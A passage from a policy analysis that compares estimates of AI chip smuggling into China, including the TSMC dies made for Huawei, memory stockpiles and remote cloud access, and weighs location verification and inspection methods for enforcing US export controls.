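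Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two models, with more weight on diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The result is 660,000, which is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 despite the weighting, because both models produce some very high totals and averaging spreads these across more of the results. Averaging also makes the interval narrower than either model's. Some of that precision is probably unjustified, because both models depend on news coverage and five of the 12 cases appear in both sets of evidence. If reporters have missed a whole class of smugglers, both models' estimates will be too low.

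### Other estimates, and the 2023 forecast

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, although the true number could have been between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. It simulated the two routes that Grunewald and Aird had described, shell companies and cloud fronts, using more recent data on order sizes. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year and 6% of the computing power for inference (running trained models).

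In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria kept the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's later comparison.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 chips (103,000 H100-equivalents) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 chips (312,000) | 378,000 chips (452,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 chips (159,000) | 280,000 chips (480,000) | 466,000 chips (663,000) |

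The estimates are close, but they share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's ranges for vendors and sales. All three also change when new cases are reported. Before the Super Micro indictment, Zakaria's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100-equivalents, and adding that one case raised it by 30%. The chips in the case had crossed the border long before, so the increase reflects new information about past smuggling.

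Epoch AI's estimate is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47% higher in computing power, so about half of the gap in computing power comes from the type of chip. Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were from the Hopper generation, while CNAS assumes about 67%, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that roughly half were Blackwell chips, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100.

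Customs records offer a check that does not depend on what reporters or prosecutors noticed. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, researchers compared Malaysian and Chinese records of trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than a quarter of the median estimate, through Malaysia alone. Trade records often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as how each side treats goods in transit, and not every server contains restricted chips. Still, the gap makes the low end of the estimates harder to believe.

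In 2023, Grunewald and Aird forecast for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that 5,500 chips would be smuggled in 2025, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. They gave about a 20% chance of more than 25,000, assuming no new countermeasures. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 50 times their forecast, and both it and ChinaTalk's median are above the top of their interval.

Grunewald and Aird's forecast was too low partly because they assumed smaller operations. The front company in the Super Micro case allegedly bought up to 80,000 chips over two years, five times as many as a front company in their scenario. They also lowered their overall forecast because they felt that large-scale smuggling would be harder in practice than it looked, and they published three weeks before the rule that banned the A800 and H800. Grunewald later co-authored the 2025 CNAS estimate.

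None of these models estimates Nvidia's share. The researchers scaled up evidence about Nvidia chips, so the totals reflect the mix of makers in the known cases. If smugglers had moved 100,000 AMD accelerators unnoticed, the models could not reveal it. The overall forecast from 2023 covers every maker's chips but does not break them down by maker. Quoting 660,000 H100-equivalents as the amount of smuggled Nvidia computing power therefore requires an assumption about who made the undetected chips, which at a 25% detection rate are most of the total.

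### Processor dies that TSMC made for Huawei

One breach of US controls that involved no Nvidia chips may have supplied as much computing power as all the smuggling. The controls bar TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, from making advanced chips for Huawei, whose Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. A foundry manufactures dies to other companies' designs. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a processor's circuits, which a packaging company then joins to memory.

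Evidence emerged in October 2024 that TSMC had made dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B anyway. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cites a Reuters report that Huawei had placed the orders through Sophgo, a Chinese company. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei. According to an account on SemiWiki, TSMC cut ties with Sophgo, reported the transactions to US authorities and repeated that it had not supplied Huawei directly since September 2020.

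The quantities are large, but they come from officials and analysts rather than a court. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The newer Ascend 910C contains two dies, so this would be enough for a million chips. SemiWiki reports a higher figure from Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who said Sophgo bought about $500 million of wafers, the silicon discs from which dies are cut, and resold around 2.9 million dies to Huawei.

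ChinaTalk counts an Ascend 910C as about 0.77 H100-equivalents, so two million dies would make at most about 770,000 H100-equivalents, and 2.9 million would make at most 1.1 million. Some dies fail during packaging, which would lower these totals. ChinaTalk's count of finished chips acquired in China gives another limit of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, from 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Those chips needed about 1.9 million dies, slightly fewer than TSMC reportedly supplied, although some of the dies came from the Chinese foundry SMIC.

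Even so, the TSMC dies are in the same range as Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 for smuggling. They are easy to overlook because statistics usually count the finished processors as Chinese. ChinaTalk, for example, lists all of Huawei's chips as "homegrown" computing power. The dies were also much cheaper than smuggled servers. Servers with 770,000 H100-equivalents would have cost nearly $14 billion at the prices in the Super Micro case, compared with $500 million for the wafers, though the wafer figure excludes memory, packaging and the servers themselves.

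CSIS describes the shipments as a violation of US export controls. Who was responsible depends largely on what TSMC knew about its customer or should have asked. CNAS noted in 2025 that TSMC was under investigation, and cited a Reuters report that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

The US has since changed what a foundry must check. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published that January, put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. As 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains for the Korean newspaper ETNews, a foundry or packaging company must presume that any processor made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a controlled AI chip. It then needs a licence unless it can show otherwise. Until November 2026 it had three ways to do so:

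- The US government had approved or authorized the chip's designer.
- The foundry had verified the chip itself.
- A packaging company on a US-approved list had verified that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, the standard limit.

Smaller designers without US approval mostly relied on the second and third. The November 2026 rule removes both for any designer based, or with its ultimate parent, in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. According to 이, the rule is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a disguised designer in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to stay under the transistor limit.

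A designer in a country outside those groups can still use the quicker routes, as long as any Chinese parent company stays hidden. Enforcement is another weakness. In August 2026 a member of the House of Representatives was still urging the government to enforce the earlier rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. But the channel through Sophgo closed in 2024, so the TSMC dies are best seen as one very large past breach, which location checks on Nvidia chips could not have detected.

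### Restricted memory chips

Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, published on 5 December 2024, set out the new restrictions on HBM. Chinese companies had prepared for them. CSIS says news of the plan had leaked to Bloomberg that August.

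They stockpiled 13 million stacks, of which 11.4 million came from Samsung, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million of these in the month between the announcement of the restrictions and their start. The stockpile would be enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

Most of this was probably lawful. Buying a product the month before a ban undermines the ban's purpose but doesn't violate it. Huawei's share is less clear, because the US had restricted sales to Huawei by name since 2019, and Samsung and SK Hynix, the other large Korean supplier, both said they had stopped doing business with it. If another Chinese company bought the memory and passed it on to Huawei, that transfer could have been a breach even before December 2024.

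The memory and the dies go into the same processors, so adding 1.2 million H100-equivalents to the TSMC figure would count the same chips twice. The supply of memory may limit how many processors Huawei can finish. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to make several million Ascend dies with modest improvements in its yield, the share of dies that work. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis also expected the memory stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and saw no domestic supply that could fill the gap.

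If that was right, smuggled memory has become more valuable. Each Ascend 910C needs about eight stacks, so a million smuggled stacks would be enough to complete about 125,000 processors, or nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents. There doesn't seem to be a public estimate of how many stacks have entered China illegally since the restrictions began, which leaves a potentially large gap in any calculation of total evasion.

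### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that never enter China. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that they had remote access to about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than either ChinaTalk's or Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

To get this figure, Zakaria added up the possible sizes of known projects, then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia, and Zakaria included American, European and other Asian data centres based on tender documents and other reports. He has reason to call the result "the mother of all uncertainties", because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

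*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that, of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, about 9 million are available to rent, which sets a very loose ceiling on how much Chinese companies could be renting. If ChinaTalk's median estimate is right, they are using about 11% of those 9 million.

Zakaria's four categories (legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and remote access) add up to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* reached almost the same total by estimating how much computing power China's AI industry needs for its workloads. The match supports the total but doesn't show how it divides among the four categories, because a model runs the same way on a smuggled chip as on a rented one. If smuggling were twice as large and remote access smaller by the same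 amount, the two totals would agree just as closely.

Foreign data centres seem suitable for large-scale training, although Zakaria also suspects that they are too far away. In training, the heavy traffic runs between chips in the same data centre, and TechSpot's *Alibaba, ByteDance moving AI training offshore* describes large Chinese companies training their models abroad. A Singapore data-centre executive called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware while staying within the rules.

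Renting chips remotely, which sends only data across a border, was within the rules. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, and confirmed this in 2014, as Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. From November 2023, a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy a server containing the chips, but not to rent the same server from a Malaysian company.

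ChinaTalk's estimate covers clusters that Chinese companies built abroad as well as ordinary rentals. If a Chinese subsidiary owned the chips in one of those clusters without a licence, that was evasion even before the rules changed. Whether earlier arrangements for Chinese companies were legal is disputed, and Morrison Foerster says the November 2026 rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" on the question.

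BIS (2026) presented that rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. The rule regulates the supply of chips instead of the rental contract. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

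"Significant" means a combined total processing performance above 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, which is small for a modern data centre. Renting ChinaTalk's million H100-equivalents from sites below the threshold would take about 1,350 separate sites. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies when an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

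The rule has two important limits. First, it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. This exemption may be large, since recommending videos is ByteDance's main business and an outsider would have trouble telling what a given cluster was doing. The second limit is temporary: the Bureau of Industry and Security says data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". In early December 2026, much of the existing remote access is therefore in a grace period that ends on 17 February 2027.

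Lenders have reacted before the deadline. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders within a week of the rule taking effect. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal. Host governments also have a reason to cooperate, since countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence rules, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

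### Smuggling's share under different definitions

Some of what people call loopholes was lawful access rather than evasion. ChinaTalk puts China's legal purchases of foreign AI chips at 460,000 H100-equivalents, of which A800s, H800s and H20s made up about 378,000. The controls may have been badly designed, but Nvidia and its customers complied with them. The memory stockpile was also mostly lawful, as was renting from foreign-owned data centres until November 2026.

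The table uses Epoch AI's median for smuggling, 770,000 H100-equivalents for the TSMC dies, and ChinaTalk's median for remote access. It leaves out memory.

| What counts as evasion | H100-equivalents | Smuggling's share |
|---|---|---|
| Only finished chips moved into China without a licence | 660,000 | 100% |
| Smuggled chips and the TSMC dies | 1,430,000 | 46% |
| Smuggled chips, the TSMC dies and all remote access, lawful or not | 2,456,000 | 27% |
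| Smuggled chips and all remote access, as if every renter lacked a licence it needed | 1,686,000 | 39% |

The premise is true under the first definition, but only because that definition treats evasion and smuggling as the same thing. The second definition comes closest to what the law prohibited up to the end of 2025, and under it the premise is nearly as likely to be true as false. Smuggling's share runs from 27% to 68% across Epoch AI's 90% interval. If the 770,000 figure for the TSMC dies is right, the shape of that interval implies a little under a 40% chance that smuggling exceeded the dies.

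However, raw speed probably overstates the usefulness of the dies. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese processors perform as well as their specifications suggest. Of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025 whose training hardware was known, CNAS found that only two had been trained on Chinese chips. If an Ascend is worth half its nominal speed to a Chinese developer, smuggling's share under the second definition rises to 63%. Smuggled chips have a drawback too, because Nvidia won't repair them, though Chinese engineers may be able to.

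The choice of period matters even more, because the Sophgo channel for TSMC dies had closed by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents, so smuggling was probably most of that year's evasion, unless the unmeasured trade in memory or unlicensed ownership abroad was very large. A location requirement adopted now can only affect future evasion, so a supporter of Nvidia-first verification can fairly exclude the TSMC dies.

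The same supporter cannot leave out remote access, because the new rule makes much of it illegal without a licence. If the quantities stayed the same, smuggling would still make up more than half of evasion as long as less than about 64% of the rented computing power was still rented in breach of the rule. If a third of it was, smuggling's share would be about 66%. The actual proportion in breach depends on how many licences BIS grants, how much computing power falls under the recommender exemption, and how many operators ignore the rule. None of this will be clear before the grace period ends in February.

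In the earlier hypothetical case, smuggling made up 80% of evasion, and location checks on Nvidia chips prevented about 46% of all evasion. With the other assumptions unchanged, the checks would prevent about 38% if smuggling made up 66% of evasion, and about 22% if it made up 39%.

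## How a chip's location can be verified

Those percentages all assume that location checks would stop 80% of smuggled Nvidia chips, an assumption nobody has tested. The actual share stopped would depend on how well a check can show that a chip has left its authorized location and how quickly someone acts on the result.

Satellite positioning works badly in data centres because GPS signals often can't get through the walls, and a chip's owner could fake them (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024), Brass and Aarne recommended timing how long messages take to travel to and from the chip instead. This is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and they judged it precise enough for enforcing export controls.

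### Timing a signed reply

In delay-based location verification, a trusted computer called a landmark server sends the chip an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The server checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied (a step called attestation), and measures how long the exchange took.

The number changes every time, so a smuggler can't record an old reply and play it back. He also can't leave a cheap computer near the server to answer for a chip that is now in Shenzhen, because the computer wouldn't have the chip's key. James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and is very small and hard to remove, though someone with highly specialized tools might manage it.

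The speed of light then limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms). Because the signal has to travel out and back, each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most about 100 km.

If a chip licensed for a data centre in Singapore takes 5 ms to reply to a server there, after subtracting processing time, the chip is within 500 km of the server. That area includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore. But it rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 ms over fibre. Light travels about 50% faster through air than through fibre, so a radio or laser link could extend the radius to 750 km, which still excludes Hong Kong.

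The server records only the total time, not how much of it the chip spent processing. If the server subtracts 2 ms for signing and the chip can sign in 1 ms, it will place the chip up to 100 km too close. The safe choice is to subtract the shortest time in which the chip could sign, or nothing at all, and accept a larger circle.

Real networks make the circle larger still, because cables rarely run straight and every router adds a delay. The procedure in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a separate memo informed by interviews with seven professors, therefore begins with setting up and calibrating the landmark servers. Once the operators know how slow the local routes usually are, they can use a delay to estimate a chip's location more narrowly than the physical limit alone would allow. The narrower estimate is less secure, because a smuggler could use an unusually direct private cable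 to make a distant chip look close, while no equipment can send a signal faster than the physical limit.

Using several servers also narrows down the chip's location. Each reply puts the chip inside a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap (*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). The precision depends on how densely the servers are placed, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives figures of 79 km and 298 km.

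### Northern Vietnam and other places close to China

An uncertainty of a few hundred kilometres in a chip's location matters in northern Vietnam, which borders China, but not in Singapore. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced shipments of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through several countries, including Vietnam.

Hanoi is about 140 km from the nearest point on the Chinese border. A 5 ms reply to a server in Hanoi would be consistent with a chip in Nanning, a large Chinese city about 330 km away. To rule out China, the reply must take less than 1.4 ms. A chip in Hanoi with a good connection could probably reply that quickly. A precision of 79 km would be enough to rule out China, but a precision of 298 km would not.

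A chip's location is harder to verify closer to the border. Suppose the data centre is 20 km from China and 120 km from the server in Hanoi. The signal needs at least 1.2 ms for the round trip, and any reply slower than 1.4 ms could have come from the Chinese side. That leaves 0.2 ms in total for detours, routers and any signing time the server can't safely subtract. Putting a server inside the data centre shortens the route, but the allowance for unexplained delay is still 0.2 ms, because it depends on how far the chip is from the border.

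Taiwan has a milder version of the problem, since Taipei is less than 200 km from the mainland coast. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that chip users near such borders may need network-based checks, which it describes as a useful supplement but insufficient on their own. A regulator could also send inspectors, or refuse to license large data centres within about 50 km of the border. Most of the chips in the known cases went through Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the simple test works well.

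### Slow replies, silent chips and rented chips

Alpay and Alpay point out that timing can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because an operator can add delay but can't remove it. A reply that takes 40 ms to reach the Singapore server puts the chip within 4,000 km, an area that contains Singapore, Hong Kong and Shanghai. The chip could be in Shanghai, or in the building next to the server on a congested network. Timing could prove that a chip was in China only if the chip replied quickly to a server in or near China, and a smuggler can prevent that by slowing every reply.

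A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. Regulators therefore have to treat a missing reply as a warning, because otherwise smugglers could evade verification completely and without consequence by disconnecting their chips. Persistently slow replies also have to count as a warning.

Many chips that haven't been smuggled will also fail to respond, though. Some will be in transit, in storage or broken, and some secure data centres have no outside connection. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year to ordinary failures, and one with Megaspeed's 136,000 would lose about 600. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's chips left about 50,000 unaccounted for. A few unresponsive chips are weak evidence of smuggling,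 but tens of thousands of missing ones would stand out even in noisy data.

To notice chips that don't reply, somebody needs a list of which chips should be replying and from where. IAPS recommended a central registry for this reason. The registry would also need a deadline for installing new chips, since otherwise a front company could claim for years that it hadn't installed its servers yet.

The deadline affects how much smuggling the checks could stop. If a front company planned to buy chips at a steady rate for two years, had three months to connect each batch, and lost its suppliers three months after the first batch missed that deadline, it would get six months of purchases instead of 24. The checks would then stop 75% of its trade, close to the 80% assumed earlier. If it instead lost its suppliers a year after the missed deadline, the checks would stop less than 40%.

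Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

Even a perfect reply shows only where a chip is. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass a location check in either case. This is a weak objection to using location checks to catch smuggling, since a smuggled chip by definition moves, but the checks would miss nearly all unlicensed remote access.

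### Prototypes and running costs

The basic method works on real hardware. Avellar and Grunewald report that somebody has built a "rudimentary version" for Nvidia's H100. The prototype used ordinary servers rented from Google's cloud as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so a full system might not need special buildings or machines. Google may have more experience with such methods than anyone. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that two people told Reuters in 2025 that Google's parent company, Alphabet, used something similar to protect its in-house AI chips against theft.

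Nvidia has since built its own version. In December 2025 it was preparing software that would monitor a customer's chips and estimate their location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Nvidia planned to offer the software on some chips before others, and customers could choose whether to install it. A year later, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed this technology, called Fleet Intelligence, "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). If installation is still voluntary, the software seems unlikely to catch anyone who knowingly smuggles chips.

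Published estimates suggest the technology would be inexpensive. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware work at less than $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. The upper figure would buy about 45 of the AI servers that Greg Lui allegedly shipped to Asia. The estimates leave out the registry and the investigators a working system would need to follow up missing chips. In a year with thousands of alerts, the investigators could easily cost more than the technology.

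The firmware estimate also depends on where the signing happens. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* summarizes three options considered by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Adding signing to ordinary software is the cheapest option and the least secure. New hardware would be the most secure, but it couldn't be added to chips that customers already own. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise because the chipmaker can update it on those chips.

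### CSET's assessment

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most detailed assessment so far. It concludes that the US could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and that this would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also argues that location verification has serious shortcomings, which have received too little attention.

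In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise explained to Tavenner in October 2026 how the team had compared ways of verifying a chip's location. The team considered physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, and assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

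The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two remaining methods with the number of diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections did not find more chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario. This is strong evidence that delay-based checks are at least as cost-effective as inspections, at least within the range of assumptions the team tried, but much weaker evidence about how many chips would stay out of China. Feldgoise thinks the extra cost to smugglers could deter some of them, but calls the exact amount "unknowable".

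Proposals differ on who should run the system, which matters for a rule that starts with one maker. Avellar and Grunewald would have the chip makers set up the landmark servers. CSET prefers a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest, and wants a single body to be responsible for tracking where each chip belongs, even after several resales. McGuire's account of Megaspeed supports CSET's view. He calls the affair "a massive compliance failure inside Nvidia" and a warning about leaving enforcement to private companies. A maker that runs its own checks has to report missing chips that its own customers bought, and then stop selling to those customers.

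CSET also proposes letting companies start with any method that meets the four criteria. After a testing period, BIS could require the one that worked best. This would answer some doubts about mandating a system that nobody has run worldwide, but it would delay reliable coverage.

### Inspections and random returns

Regulators can check a chip's location without relying on features built into the chip. The table compares the main options. CSET uses the term "mail-in inspection" for returning chips to an inspector.

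| Method | Main cost | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald | Meets CSET's four criteria | Help needed from the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based checks | Firmware, landmark servers | High | Yes | Keys and firmware |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors and travel | High | Yes | Serial numbers |
| Video inspection | Cameras, auditors' time | Medium | No | Serial numbers |
| Random return requests | Shipping, spare chips, secure storage | High | No | Serial numbers |

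On-site inspection is the established method. Inspectors visit a data centre, compare a sample of serial numbers with export records and take photographs. The work is slow and expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve it for high-risk exports and for following up warnings from other checks.

Inspection visits can also fail. The Super Micro indictment alleges that smugglers set out non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas, and that one defendant pretended to be an assistant from the local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone present, look for tampered labels and make sure the machines run. The most convincing test would be to switch on a chip and verify its signature, but that again depends on the maker's key.

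An auditor can inspect a site by video instead of travelling to it, either by watching through fixed cameras or by directing an employee with a handheld one. The auditor can ask to see a particular rack or to have a code held up to the lens. The video feed could be faked, however, and AI has made this much easier. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another and surrounding the guarded equipment with laser scanners, a technique borrowed from nuclear inspections. These measures would make fraud harder, but they would also offset much of what is saved by not travelling.

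The newest idea is random return requests, in which BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so they could handle the removal, and BIS could lend the owner a spare. The offices would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a replica or a swapped serial number, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

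A few requests would be enough to expose a large fraud. If a company has sent 80% of its chips to China, as in Grunewald and Aird's cloud-front scenario, BIS would have a 99% chance of picking at least one missing chip with three random requests. If the company has sent only 1%, BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95% chance.

Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET about this method, and CSET's doubts about its security seem reasonable. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler who still had access to the chip might bring it back in time. That would be difficult after a sale to a Chinese customer, and very difficult for many chips at once. Random returns are therefore probably better at catching the large cloud fronts than CSET suggests.

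More generally, inspections can miss what is kept outside the sites they cover. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme partly because its early system inspected only known facilities. Similarly, an inspector in Malaysia can discover that chips are missing without learning where they went. Still, none of the three alternatives needs a new feature in the chip, so they are easier than delay-based checks to extend from Nvidia to every other maker.

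### Whether the technology is ready

The chip industry mainly objects that nobody has shown location checks work on a global scale. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies asked Congress for a full review of feasibility and standards before it legislated, according to Transformer. In March 2026 the association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

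Nvidia has apparently been more positive in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had said the company could implement the measures. He summarized their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

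Foster said that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. As a sponsor, he also has an interest in the outcome. But he is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood the technical answer. In May 2025, Reuters had already found independent experts who agreed with him that much of the technology was built into Nvidia's chips. AI Frontiers reported that Nvidia acknowledged around the same time that it could develop a system for sending limited data about a chip's location. Foster's account is believable mainly because it goes little further than what Nvidia had already said and built publicly.

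The association's description of the checks as "untested" is fair if it means that nobody has run them on millions of chips whose owners are trying to defeat them. But "infeasible" is hard to defend after the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own software. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that companies create a catch-22 when they oppose deploying the system and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to wait. CSET's testing period looks like a sensible way out.

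The trade bodies also argued that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks, and so can't answer a remote server. This does limit the method. For those sites, the CAIS Action Fund points to the on-site audits and company certifications that the bill allows instead. An audit would be a reasonable substitute, but a certification would be weak, at least if it came from a company under suspicion.

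### Backdoors, kill switches and China's objections

Nvidia has publicly objected more on grounds of security than feasibility. It has said that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. According to Transformer, Nvidia worries that foreign customers will suspect its chips of having both if the US government requires a tracking feature.

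Delay-based verification reveals that a chip with a certain key replied to a server within a certain time, but nothing about the data or AI model on the chip. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that it would not reveal the chip's exact location either. Data-centre operators already record each chip's temperature and power use, and the CAIS Action Fund argues that power use is more revealing than location, because it can show when a company is training a model. Companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

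A location check gives law enforcement no way to read private messages, so the usual historical comparison, with the Clipper Chip, is technically a poor one. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and later abandoned, and it had a built-in way for law enforcement to read such messages.

The worry about kill switches is better founded. The CAIS Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the passage it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring features that hinder a chip's operation. It doesn't ban those features. In 2025 Foster wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and in November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. A customer in Malaysia could reasonably see the location check as a first step towards remote control, whatever the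 present bill says.

The chip's key sits in a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep data safe even from the computer's own operating system. The R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that giving this area a new route to the network would expose it to attack and defeat its purpose. The landmark servers would also become targets, and an attacker could overwhelm them with traffic until legitimate chips appeared to be missing.

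R Street is right that new code in such a sensitive place is a risk, especially if every chip would then share the same flaw. But the claim that the new route would defeat the purpose of the protected area is overstated. Chips already use their keys to prove their identity to distant computers, and cloud companies rely on this feature for their customers' security. A location check could use the same exchange and add a clock at the server's end. The added risk would depend on how much new code the check needs, which outsiders could judge better if Nvidia published its design.

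China's government has also objected. After calls in Washington for location checks, China's top cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about whether its chips contained backdoors, Reuters reported. Nvidia strongly denied that they did. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could add location verification without weakening its products' security, but that probably won't satisfy a government that distrusts any firmware an American company can update.

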